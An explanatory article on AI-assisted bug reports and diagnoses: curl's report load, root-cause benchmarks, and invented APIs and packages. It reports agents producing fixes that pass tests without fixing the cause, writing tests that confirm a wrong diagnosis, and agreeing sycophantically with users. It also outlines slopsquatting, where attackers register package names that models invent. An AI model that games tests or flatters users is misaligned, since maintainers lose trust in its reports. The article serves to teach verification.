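People also overrate severity. Stenberg joked that reporters called every flaw critical because of the old reward for Critical flaws. In *ignore the slop*, he writes that models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at choosing a severity, and that human reporters are too. Even maintainers sometimes change their minds about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In an email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that one Friday that month he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug.

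A contributor therefore can't be expected to get every rating right, but it is reasonable to expect them to read the documentation and name a realistic program that the fault would affect. A contributor who can't think of such a program can report the fault as a bug without calling it a vulnerability.

### The hours of review

In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. A report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. Assuming an average of 3.5 people at one hour each gives a middle estimate of 3.5 person-hours.

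Multiplying by the number of reports per week gives the weekly load. The table uses two reports a week for the first half of 2025 and 3.5 for later that year. In April 2026, a report arrived every 20 hours on average, or 8.4 a week.

| Period | Reports a week | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 3 hours | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| Later in 2025 | 3.5 | 5 hours | 12 hours | 42 hours |
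| April 2026 | 8.4 | 13 hours | 29 hours | 101 hours |

These figures are based on the assumption that a report took as long to review in 2026 as in 2025, but nobody has measured whether it did. Working reproducers probably sped up reviewing, while longer reports with subtler claims probably slowed it down.

On the middle estimate, the workload roughly quadrupled between early 2025 and April 2026, even though the fabricated reports had stopped. Fabrications had never taken up most of the time. When curl received two reports a week and 20% were fabricated, the fabrications took about an hour and a half a week, or somewhat more if they were slower than average to refute. The increase in volume added 22 hours a week.

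The team did find more real vulnerabilities per hour of work. When 5% of reports were confirmed, it had to spend about 70 hours reading 20 reports to find one. At 15.5%, finding one took six or seven reports and about 23 hours.

But each real vulnerability also needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it and a public advisory, and the table doesn't include that work. At these rates, the team went from one real vulnerability every ten weeks to more than one a week. Stenberg noted in April that very few reporters helped with a fix.

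Stenberg's own account suggests that the middle estimate is too low, at least for him. At one hour per report, he would have spent a little over an hour a day on reports in April 2026, but in a post from that month, reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote of "hours per day". In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by late May reports, including fixes and advisories, took up almost all of his working days. His wife had begun to worry about his hours. Some of his colleagues, who are not employed to work on curl, might have only three hours a week for the project.

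In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest. Bressers (2026) interviewed two of them for *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan* and reports that little happened as a result. Bressers sums up their difficulty by noting that vulnerabilities have become far easier to find but no easier to fix.

### Lesser vulnerabilities in the open

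The reports kept coming after the break. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report Low and Medium severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues. Only High and Critical reports still go privately to HackerOne. Over the past few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below High severity, so most of the work now happens in public.

A maintainer first labels each public report as awaiting assessment, and anybody may comment. The team then marks it as Low, Medium or not a vulnerability, and will reconsider if given a convincing argument. Stenberg does not expect the work per report to shrink, but he hopes more people will share it. Researchers already run their models over every published fix to look for mistakes and omissions, and they can now do so before the release.

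The drawback is that attackers can read about these flaws before most users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this only for lesser flaws. He also considered dropping Low vulnerabilities altogether, but if curl refused to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter could appeal and somebody else would issue it.

Under the new rules, reporters have to judge a flaw's severity before they know where to report it. If they rate it too high and send it to HackerOne, they only have to resubmit it on GitHub, but if they rate it too low, they make a dangerous flaw public. Stenberg thinks the second mistake is unlikely, because reporters practically never understate what they have found, and anyone in doubt can still ask on HackerOne.

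He has also written a guide to good reports, based on more than a thousand that curl has received. He does not mind whether a person or a model found the problem. He asks reporters to check that the documentation does not already describe the behaviour, and to open with a few sentences of their own on what the problem is and what harm it does. Anyone who can't write those sentences needs to study the problem further. He also wants the report to name the version tested, ideally the earliest one affected, and to include a patch, even an imperfect one.

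Above all, a security report should contain a reproducer that the maintainers can build and run. They turn it into a test for the fix, so if the reporter leaves it out, they have to write one themselves.

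## How often a model's bug diagnosis is right

curl's confirmed rate depends on the people who send reports as well as on the models they use. Some of them discard a model's bad ideas before writing, and others forward everything. To measure the models alone, researchers need failures whose causes they already know, so that they can give each one to a model and mark the answer. Most of these test sets, or benchmarks, come from large online services rather than from libraries like curl.

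### Failures with a known cause

An online service usually consists of many programs that send each other requests. When one fails, those that depend on it fail too, and users may see an error several steps away from its cause. Engineers search for the cause in telemetry, which includes log messages, traces of which program called which, and measurements such as processor load.

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with 68 GB of telemetry. Three engineers removed any failure whose recorded cause they could not confirm from the data. A model receives a half-hour window and must name the component that failed first, the time, the reason, or a combination of these. It can pick from a list of possible components and reasons, but scores a point only if every element of its answer is right.

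The best model in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the cases when it could write and run code to search the telemetry. It correctly answered about 17% of the questions that required one element, 9% of those that required two, and none of those that required all three.

Even a correct answer could contain a wrong diagnosis. One question about the bank asked which component had failed, but not why. Claude correctly named the server Tomcat01 but gave lost network packets as the reason, when the recorded reason was network delay. The answer still earned a full point.

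Newer models do much better on the same data. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the most recent fifth of each system's failures. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5.5 solved 44.9% and GLM-5.2 solved 46.1%. With Xu and colleagues' search program, they solved only 32% and 37%, so part of the progress comes from better agents.

Both models' accuracy rose to about 58% when they could use lessons from earlier failures in the same system. Without such lessons, one agent mistakenly blamed a slowdown on a machine whose network error count had jumped more than any other figure. The lessons could have helped because that count always jumps under heavy load. The real cause was a different program that had run out of processor time, but its figures had changed less.

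Other benchmarks from 2026 use different failures and stricter or looser scoring:

- Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, used 500 failures that testers had introduced on purpose. Knowing the original fault, they could follow its effects forward to the symptom and check each step of a model's explanation.
- Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. A model that misses any cause scores zero, and one that finds them all loses points for each wrong extra.
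- Gong, Choi and colleagues, in *ORCA-Bench*, set 1,079 tasks in a running online shop and let agents read its source code. Several of them work for Traversal, which sells AI tools for this kind of diagnosis.
- Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, chose 90 cases from eight public collections, after screening out those with contradictory labels or no visible evidence. They counted an answer as right if the first component on the model's list was a true cause.

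| Benchmark | What counts as right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, Xu and colleagues | Every element the question asks for | 11% (best model, 2025) |
| OpenRCA, Huang and colleagues | The same, on the most recent cases | 46%, or 58% with lessons from earlier failures |
| OpenRCA 2.0, Fang and colleagues | The exact set of causes | 21% (average of 11 models) |
| ORCA-Bench, Gong and colleagues | Every cause, at medium difficulty | 25% (best model) |
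| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* | Every cause, with a penalty for extras | 56% (best model) |
| 90 screened cases, Bi and colleagues | The first component named | 87% (GPT-6.1 Sol, average of three runs) |

The scoring rule explains much of this variation. Fang and colleagues applied several rules to the same models. On average, the models found the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases, but they named at least one correct service in 76.0%. In 61.5%, they also connected that service to the symptom by a path that the researchers had verified. So in roughly a fifth of the cases where a model named a correct service, its explanation of how the failure spread did not match a verified path.

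A contributor who asks a model "what causes this?" usually wants the explanation as well as the location, so 87% is too optimistic. Real bug reports can also be vague. When agents in ORCA-Bench started from a message such as "users are reporting site issues", the best model found the causes in only 10% of cases. Removing the source code lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, which is encouraging for open-source contributors because they can always give the model the code.

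A longer investigation is not a sign of a better diagnosis. In the first ITBench-AA results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that ran longer investigations tended to list symptoms as causes. Bi and colleagues found that setting a model to reason harder improved accuracy by only a few points.

The choice of what to read matters more. In one of the paper's cases, the inventory program of an online shop stopped receiving requests. It logged no errors, but the shopping cart logged refused connections. GPT-6 Luna identified the inventory program as the source of the fault when it could search freely, but named the cart instead when it worked inside an older tool whose fixed procedure never opened the logs.

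These percentages do not apply directly to the bug reports a project receives. Nearly every benchmark case contains a real failure, whereas most security reports that curl received in 2025 described no vulnerability. A model that explains real failures well can still report failures that don't exist.

### Fixes that pass with the wrong cause

The nearest equivalent for ordinary bugs in a code base is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users reported to Python projects. A model writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix.

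Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing fixes from three tools, which ran on models that are now old. They found that 7.8% of the fixes failed other tests in the same project, which the benchmark did not run. They also had a model write new tests to distinguish each remaining fix from the developers' version, and 29.6% of the fixes behaved differently. Some of these could still be correct, because a problem can have several good solutions. The researchers checked 77 of the differing fixes by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of passing fixes were wrong.

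One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither number is imaginary. SymPy checked each coordinate with a function that extracts its imaginary part. With evaluation off, that function returned a value Python treats as true even when the imaginary part was zero. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. The model's fix instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but with evaluation off, SymPy would now accept imaginary coordinates.

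Newer agents still produce fixes that pass the tests but miss part of what the developers intended. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) found 7 of these in a sample of 50 passing fixes. The other 43 behaved like the developers' version.

In the same paper, researchers gave repair agents a written diagnosis before they started work. The agents consistently did better with the diagnoses, even though about half of those the researchers inspected named no cause near the fault. One agent, running the model Qwen3.5, produced 282 fixes with the diagnoses and 110 without them. The diagnoses apparently helped by getting agents to finish a fix at all. A contributor therefore can't conclude from a working fix that the diagnosis behind it was right.

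A model can also reach a passing fix by luck. *AgentLens* (2026) graded the working process in 1,136 successful runs and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the process was weak but the fix passed. The share ranges from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model, according to *DataTrace* (2026).

### How a wrong diagnosis survives

A wrong diagnosis probably seems right most often because the fix makes the symptom go away. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing vulnerabilities, includes a bug in a compiler that packs a function's arguments incorrectly. The program that runs the compiled code then crashes while reading them. An agent added a check where the crash occurred, and the input that had triggered it became harmless. But the compiler still packed the arguments incorrectly, and the check protected only one of several routines that read them.

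The crash report had pointed the agent to the wrong place because it listed only the functions that were active when the program stopped. In 92 of the benchmark's tasks, the developers made their repair outside the listed functions. In those tasks, 64% of the agents' fixes changed a listed function and still passed. Some of these fixes may be acceptable, but the figure suggests that agents often change the code where a program fails without finding out why it fails.

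As a quick first check, a contributor can revert the fix and run the reproducer again. If the crash does not return, the fix may not be what stopped it. A library may have been updated between runs, or the bug may be intermittent.

It would not have caught the agent's mistake with the compiler, because the added check did stop the crash. To catch that mistake, the contributor needs a case where the two explanations predict different results. If the fault is in the compiler, other routines will also receive badly packed arguments, so an input that reaches them should still cause problems after the fix. If the fault was only in the one routine, that input should work. The contributor then writes and runs such an input. In the SymPy example, the test is to create a point with an imaginary coordinate and see whether the library still rejects it.

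Software can generate some of these inputs. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) used AFL++, a program that searches for crashes by making many small changes to an input. Several fixes stopped the reported crash but failed on the altered inputs.

A wrong diagnosis can also go unnoticed because the agent writes a test that matches it. Suppose a program crashes on large files and an agent attributes the crash to empty file names. It adds a line that rejects empty names and a test that tries one. The test passes, which seems to confirm the diagnosis, but nobody has tried a large file.

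The usual safeguard is to run the new test on the old code, where it has to fail. The Rust project requires contributors to write the test first. Running the test on the old code catches tests that would pass without the fix, but it doesn't catch the test for empty names, which fails there because the old code accepts them. The contributor also has to compare the failure with the original report, so if users reported a crash, the test should crash too.

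Tests that depend on an unnecessary change are common. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 successful fixes and found 2,717 edits that the fixes did not need. For 22.7% of these edits, the agent's own tests failed when the edit was removed. Those tests would have passed the before-and-after check even though the bug fix did not need the edit. A test taken from the user's report avoids this problem because the user described the symptom before anyone had an explanation for it.

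Contributors can also introduce the error themselves. If a contributor writes "I think the cache is causing this", a model may produce reasons to agree, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) studies this tendency in general questions about cause and effect. In its method, the model writes out its reasoning, and a separate judge compares that reasoning with the verdict. If the reasoning contradicts the user's belief but the verdict matches it, the judge rejects the answer even when the verdict is correct, which is sensible because a verdict copied from the user adds no evidence.

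A wrong diagnosis can rest on accurate facts. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 during a failure and blamed the database. Half an hour later, coworkers reported that repairing the database had not helped. A different program's processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that program brought everything back. If the engineer had asked a model whether the database was at fault, the model could have cited the same accurate session figures.

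The effect of a repair distinguished the two explanations, because repairing the database would have restored the service if the database had been the cause. A contributor who favours one theory can test it the same way by writing down, before running anything, a result that would count against it. Asking the question again in a new session, without mentioning the theory, is easier and worth doing, but it only produces another opinion.

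### Whether a model can do the checking

Models can catch some of these mistakes themselves if they are made to return to the evidence. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied 5,000 diagnosis runs. Agents that misdiagnosed the fault had typically ignored evidence, misread it or made claims without any. In one run, the agent reached the faulty program but did not look at its measurements, then went back to the program with the symptoms and blamed that. The researchers then added two safeguards, one to tie the diagnosis to evidence and one to verify it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in every combination of model and agent they tried.

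That is good evidence for building such checks into an agent, but weaker evidence for the more common habit of pasting a finished diagnosis into a second model and asking whether it is right. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) give one reason for caution in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* They gave an agent the correct answers to OpenRCA cases that another agent had failed, and asked it to find the chain of evidence leading to each. In some cases, the evidence had been there all along. But they warn that a model that knows the answer can construct a chain that the evidence alone would not have singled out.

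A reviewing model that has read a wrong diagnosis can assemble support for it. It is better to give the second model only the code and the symptom, then compare its diagnosis with the first. If the two differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the contributor can investigate where they differ.

Testing lessons against known outcomes works better than asking for approval. The lessons that improved GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 came from models that reviewed past failures, and Huang and colleagues accepted a lesson only if it did not reduce accuracy on a separate set of failures with known causes. This test rejected 37% of the proposed lessons. By the end of one experiment, agents with lessons that passed the test solved 83% of cases on average, compared with 43% for agents with no lessons and 33% for agents whose lessons had not been tested this way. A lesson from one kind of failure can make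 other diagnoses worse. After several network failures, for example, one model began giving network problems more weight and then misdiagnosed processor and memory failures that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

A bug in an open-source project has no known correct diagnosis to check against, so the nearest substitute is a reproducer, a test that triggers the reported fault. It matters little if an agent wrote the reproducer, as long as somebody else can run it and see the fault. It matters more when the agent also uses the test to develop the fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that agents write tests and adjust their fixes to the results, which makes it harder to separate searching for a fix from judging it. A fix developed this way can pass the test without correcting the underlying bug.

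*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* gives some idea of how far an agent's own tests can be trusted. In a simulation, the researchers removed every edit that the agent's tests did not require, but never the whole fix. Only 57.5% of the removed edits were unnecessary, and about one fix in eight failed the reference tests after the removals. So the agents' tests were too strict in some places and too loose in others.

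Even when an agent has run its tests, "all tests pass" could refer to a few selected tests or to an earlier version of the fix. Contributors can run the tests themselves, or have the project's automated system run them, and read the results directly. A label such as "confirmed" also needs checking, as Mythos's findings in curl showed.

### What a second opinion is worth

The value of a check depends on what share of the claims are true to begin with. As an illustration, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 claims are true, which is similar to the share in curl's inbox in early 2025. If a model reviewing them passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it passes 45 true claims and 95 false ones. Of the 140 claims that pass, 32% are true.

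Now a second check with the same error rates, independent of the first, examines those 140 claims. On average it passes 40.5 of the true ones and 9.5 of the false ones, so 81% of the claims that pass both checks are true. In terms of odds, the calculation for k independent checks is

odds that the claim is true = (5 / 95) × (0.90 / 0.10)^k

Each check that a claim passes multiplies the odds that it is true by nine. A single check would raise the share of true claims from the 15.5% that curl confirmed in spring 2026 to 62%. But two rounds of checking also throw out 9.5 of the 50 true claims, and one of those could be a serious vulnerability.

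The 81% figure assumes that a false claim that got past the first reviewer is no more likely than any other false claim to get past the second. Two similar models do not meet this condition, because they learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistake about how a function works, and a misleading crash report will mislead both. If the second model always agrees with the first, the share of true claims stays at 32%. If it passes half of the 95 false claims that the first one passed, the share rises only to 46%.

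Repeated runs by Bi and colleagues show how strongly errors can correlate when a model reviews its own diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna, working as an agent, named a wrong component first in about 31% of cases per run. If its errors had been independent, it would have failed all three runs in about 3% of cases (0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31). It failed all three in 14 to 16%, about five times as often. Some cases were clearly hard for the model every time, though its wrong answers may have differed between runs, in which case comparing them would still have revealed a problem.

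Changing only the model helps less than one might hope. Lu and colleagues ran two models in the same agent and found that the mix of mistakes differed less between the models than between agents. Gopal and Krishnan cite a study of five models in which the main types of error persisted from the weaker models to the stronger ones. Neither result measures how often two models accept the same false claim, which is the rate needed for the calculation.

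A check that works in a different way is more likely to be independent. If a contributor builds the software and runs a reproducer, a misconception that two models share doesn't affect whether the program crashes. Suppose, again as an illustration, that this check passes 90% of true claims and only one false claim in a thousand. Of the original 1,000 claims, 45 true ones and about one false one would pass, so 98% of the claims remaining after a single run would be true, compared with 81% after two independent opinions.

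## Looking up an API: invented functions, outdated calls and packages that do not exist

Many bug diagnoses rest on a claim about what some function does, and contributors also ask models about functions directly. The answer can be wrong in five ways. Python's `datetime` module, which handles dates and times, can illustrate four of them:

- The model invents a name, such as `datetime.utc_now()`. The real function is `datetime.utcnow()`.
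- The function is real but the parameters are wrong. A model might write `datetime.utcnow(tz="UTC")`, although `utcnow()` accepts no parameters.
- The call is right for another version. The constant `datetime.UTC` exists only in Python 3.11 and later.
- The call is right but the description is wrong. A model might claim that `utcnow()` returns a time labelled as UTC, when the time it returns has no label at all.

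The fifth error occurs when a model names a package that nobody has published. Packages are bundles of code that developers download from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript).

An invented function usually fails the first time somebody runs the code, but a wrong description of a real function can go unnoticed for years. An invented package name can lead a developer to install a package that a stranger has published under that name.

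### Rare functions, and what documentation adds

Models call common functions correctly much more often than rare ones. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference with 622 small Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task gives the model some code and a comment describing the next step, and the model writes the call that comes next. The researchers test whether the call fits the real function's required and optional parameters. They do not send it to the cloud service, so a call can count as valid and still do the wrong thing.

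GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 93.7% of the tested functions that appear more than 100 times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, but only 38.6% of those that appear ten times or fewer. It solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of general programming, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that a model can call obscure functions correctly.

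Putting documentation into the prompt can help with rare functions but hurt with common ones. Jain and colleagues tested this with a search program set to find the right page only half the time. The share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid rose to 47.9% for rare functions but fell to 54.6% for common ones, because pages about the wrong function led the model to get calls wrong that it could make correctly without them.

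The researchers then added documentation only when the model's first attempt named a function missing from the index, or when the model had given the name a low probability. With this rule, GPT-4o reached 55.4% on rare functions and 94.2% on common ones.

A contributor can't see those probabilities in a chat, but can pick the right page every time, which the search program could not. When always given the right page, StarCoder2-3B, a small model, went from 42% valid calls to 89%. The function's name and list of parameters alone brought it to 87%, while a prose description brought it to only 53%. The test scored only whether the call fitted the parameters, so it could not show whether the description helped the model understand what the function does.

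Models can write code that fails even when they have the right documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries and gave 11 older models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, a short description of each change. Of the programs that used the changed function, 43% ran when the models had only the description, and 66% ran when they also had the full documentation. Having the models reason first or check their own code against the documentation helped further. Many of the remaining failures came from wrong parameters (26.6%) or from behaviour that the model had made up (16%).

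### Calls from another version

A deprecated function remains available for a while, but its developers advise against using it and usually plan to remove it. The machine-learning library PyTorch, for example, has had three names for one calculation. Its developers deprecated `torch.gels()` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq()`, then deprecated that in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. Code using each of the three names is still online, and models learn from it.

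Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 real functions that call one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. When a model called either function in the pair, it called the deprecated one 25 to 38% of the time.

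Whether the models used the old function depended mostly on the surrounding code. They used it 70 to 90% of the time when the code's original author had used it, and 9 to 18% of the time when the author had used the new one. These rates exclude the more than three quarters of cases in which the models used neither function. The largest model tested was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

A contributor to a project with old code should therefore expect the model to suggest old API calls. Sometimes the project needs those calls, since many projects deliberately stay on an old version of a library.

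Newer models can make the opposite mistake. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, tested 17 models on Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Each prompt named one of three versions, and they ran every program on all three. The table shows how often the code passed on the version the prompt named.

| Model | Qiskit 0.43 (2023) | Qiskit 1.3 (2024) | Qiskit 2.0 (2025) |
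|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 67% | 25% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 4% | 13% |

When GPT-5.4 was prompted to write code for version 1.3, 25% of its code passed on that version and 69% passed on version 2.0. The model had apparently written for the newer version.

The low figures for Qiskit 1.3 may exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted a program as failing if it triggered a deprecation warning, even if it otherwise worked, and Qiskit's developers deprecated many features in the 1.x series before removing them in 2.0. Weaker models mostly failed by trying to import things that were not there, while stronger ones more often wrote code that ran with a warning.

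*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on recent models. It tracks the functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions and has about 124,000 questions for models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the library, 33 to 71% of the functions appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters over those versions. The highest-ranked model, GPT-5.4, scored 92.0 on unchanged functions and 86.4 on changed ones.

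Including the version number in the prompt made no measurable difference. Adding a description of the wanted function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Contributors commonly write "I'm using NumPy 1.24" and assume the model will adjust. According to these results, they would do better to paste in the relevant documentation.

When the models made mistakes, they often named a real function from the right version that did something other than what the code needed. They also invented some names, but they almost never named a function that existed only in another version. When they had to list a function's parameters from memory, though, typically 6 to 14% of the parameters belonged to a different version.

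Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools and, in the main test, without reasoning. Letting some models reason raised their scores, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions still widened towards the newest releases. The researchers argue that an agent will check the installed library only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and that outdated knowledge gives it no sign of one. They did not test agents, but a contributor can guard against this problem by telling the agent to look up the function before answering.

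### Packages that nobody has published

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of invented packages, *We Have a Package for You!* They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript programs from Stack Overflow questions and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They then asked each model which packages its programs needed and compared the answers with the full package lists of PyPI and npm.

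The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those names were missing from the lists. The missing names included 205,474 different inventions. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%, while the lowest rate for an open model was 13.6%.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the experiment with five models in April 2026 and found rates of invented package names of about 4 to 5%, close to those of the best commercial models two years earlier. The one open model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. The comparison is approximate because the newer study took package names from the generated code and install commands, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them.

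Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Letting them retrieve information before answering reduced this to 11.5%. The other defences either reduced the rate by less or increased it.

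A correct name can look invented. In Python, the name in an `import` line can differ from the package name. For example, the image library scikit-image is installed as `scikit-image` but imported as `skimage`. The first versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* counted 26 correct import names as inventions shared by all five models. A contributor who searches PyPI for the import name could make the same mistake, or could find and install an unrelated package.

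### How an attacker can use an invented name

An invented package name is of little use to an attacker if the model never repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

The recurring names make an attack possible. The attacker asks a model common programming questions, notes which packages in the answers do not exist, and publishes a malicious package under one of those names. PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address upload a package and do not review first uploads. Later, a developer asks the model a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, which can be enough to run the attacker's code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* estimates that querying models on the scale of its own experiment costs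 about $1,160.

This is usually called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

In 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from a single model. But the five models of 2026 all invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models. Of these names, 54 differ by one character from the name of an existing package. Four are in a part of npm that a known organisation controls, so outsiders can't register them.

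The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether developers would install such a package. Several models had recommended the command `pip install huggingface-cli`, which names a real tool but not the package that contains it. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and PyPI recorded 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. PyPI's download figures also include automated test systems and servers that copy the whole registry, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, so the total doesn't mean that 30,000 people made the mistake.

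Agents can install a package without anybody typing the command. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, another security researcher, found instructions telling coding agents to use `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. The name seems to combine those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* reports that the instructions had reached 237 repositories and that agents were trying to install the package every day. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

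The mistake was less common than the figure of 237 suggests. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* traces all the copies to one commit of AI-written instructions that no human had reviewed, which then spread as people copied the repository. One person checking the name would have prevented this. npm already protects against misspelt versions of popular names (Durnas, *What is Slopsquatting?*), but `react-codeshift` is not an obvious misspelling of anything.

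Xygeni, which sells security software, describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports` that models recommend in place of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The malicious package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* gives the best estimate of how often outsiders register invented names. Its author published the list of shared names by mistake, then checked six months later whether anyone had used it. Of all 2,282 names that the models had invented, 25 had been taken, or about 1%. The rate was the same for published and unpublished names, although the study was too small to detect anything but a large difference. One of the 25 packages contained malware. The author did not inspect the code of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to protect the names,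 as Eriksen did.

If a model invents 4% of the packages it names and somebody has registered 1% of those, about one recommendation in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package, and most of these may be harmless. That is a low risk for one developer, though an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most often. Older malware adds to the risk, since at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

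Checking that a package exists does not protect anyone from this attack, because the attacker's aim is to create that package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models running on ordinary computers, and a detection program flagged 179 of their package recommendations. Of these, 90 would have passed the check because they existed on PyPI, but their records there looked suspicious. The rest did not exist. Many of the 90 were outdated or informal names for well-known projects, such as `pil` for Pillow, which accounted for 36. The program also flagged Mozilla's `taskgraph`, so a suspicious record does not prove that a package is malicious.

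### Soundslice and the feature that did not exist

Models can invent a product's features as persistently as they invent packages. Soundslice is a website whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into music that people can play and edit. In 2025 its founder, Adrian Holovaty, began to see uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the error logs. The screenshots contained guitar music written in keyboard characters, a format called ASCII tablature that Soundslice had never supported.

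In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) writes that ChatGPT was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature there to hear it played, a feature Soundslice did not have. Holovaty found this out by trying ChatGPT after being puzzled for weeks. The company considered putting up disclaimers but decided to build the feature, which had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write that year. Holovaty was happy to help the users but felt that misinformation had forced the company to build it.

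The users had, in a sense, tested ChatGPT's claim when they tried the import and it failed. But a failed import looks the same whether the feature is broken or never existed. In an open-source project, such a user might well file a bug report saying the import no longer works. The user should first look for evidence that it ever worked, such as a documentation page or an entry in the changelog, which lists the changes in each version.

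When a model falsely claims that a product has a feature, a small company that controls the product can add it. A project usually can't add every function a model invents, and each one it adds is more code to maintain.

### The checks, cheapest first

Suppose a contributor wants to save the current time as a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. A model suggests `datetime.utcnow().timestamp()` and describes it as returning the current UTC timestamp. The times below are rough estimates.

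The contributor first looks for the name in the version that the project uses, which takes a few seconds:

`python3 -c "from datetime import datetime; print(datetime.utcnow)"`

If Python finds a function in the installed package, the model did not invent it. The installed code is a better place to check than the online documentation, which can be incomplete. Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size` had been part of PyTorch since its earliest releases but did not appear in the official documentation until July 2024.

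Reading the signature, which lists a function's parameters, takes under a minute with Python's `help()` command. `utcnow()` accepts no parameters, and the model's code passes none. For other functions, this step catches most invented parameters. It is less conclusive when the signature contains `**kwargs`, which lets the function accept named parameters beyond those listed.

The model's explanation still looks right at this point. Python's source even describes `utcnow()` in one line as constructing "a UTC datetime", as shown in Python's *Fix inconsistency in deprecation warnings in datetime module*.

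The full documentation takes a few minutes to read, and the contributor has to select the right version on the website. It contains the warning that exposes the mistake, and Willison quotes that warning in *Fixes for datetime UTC warnings in Python*. Many `datetime` functions treat a time without a time zone as local time, and `utcnow()` returns a time without a time zone. Reading the documentation would also have ruled out three of Mythos's five findings in curl.

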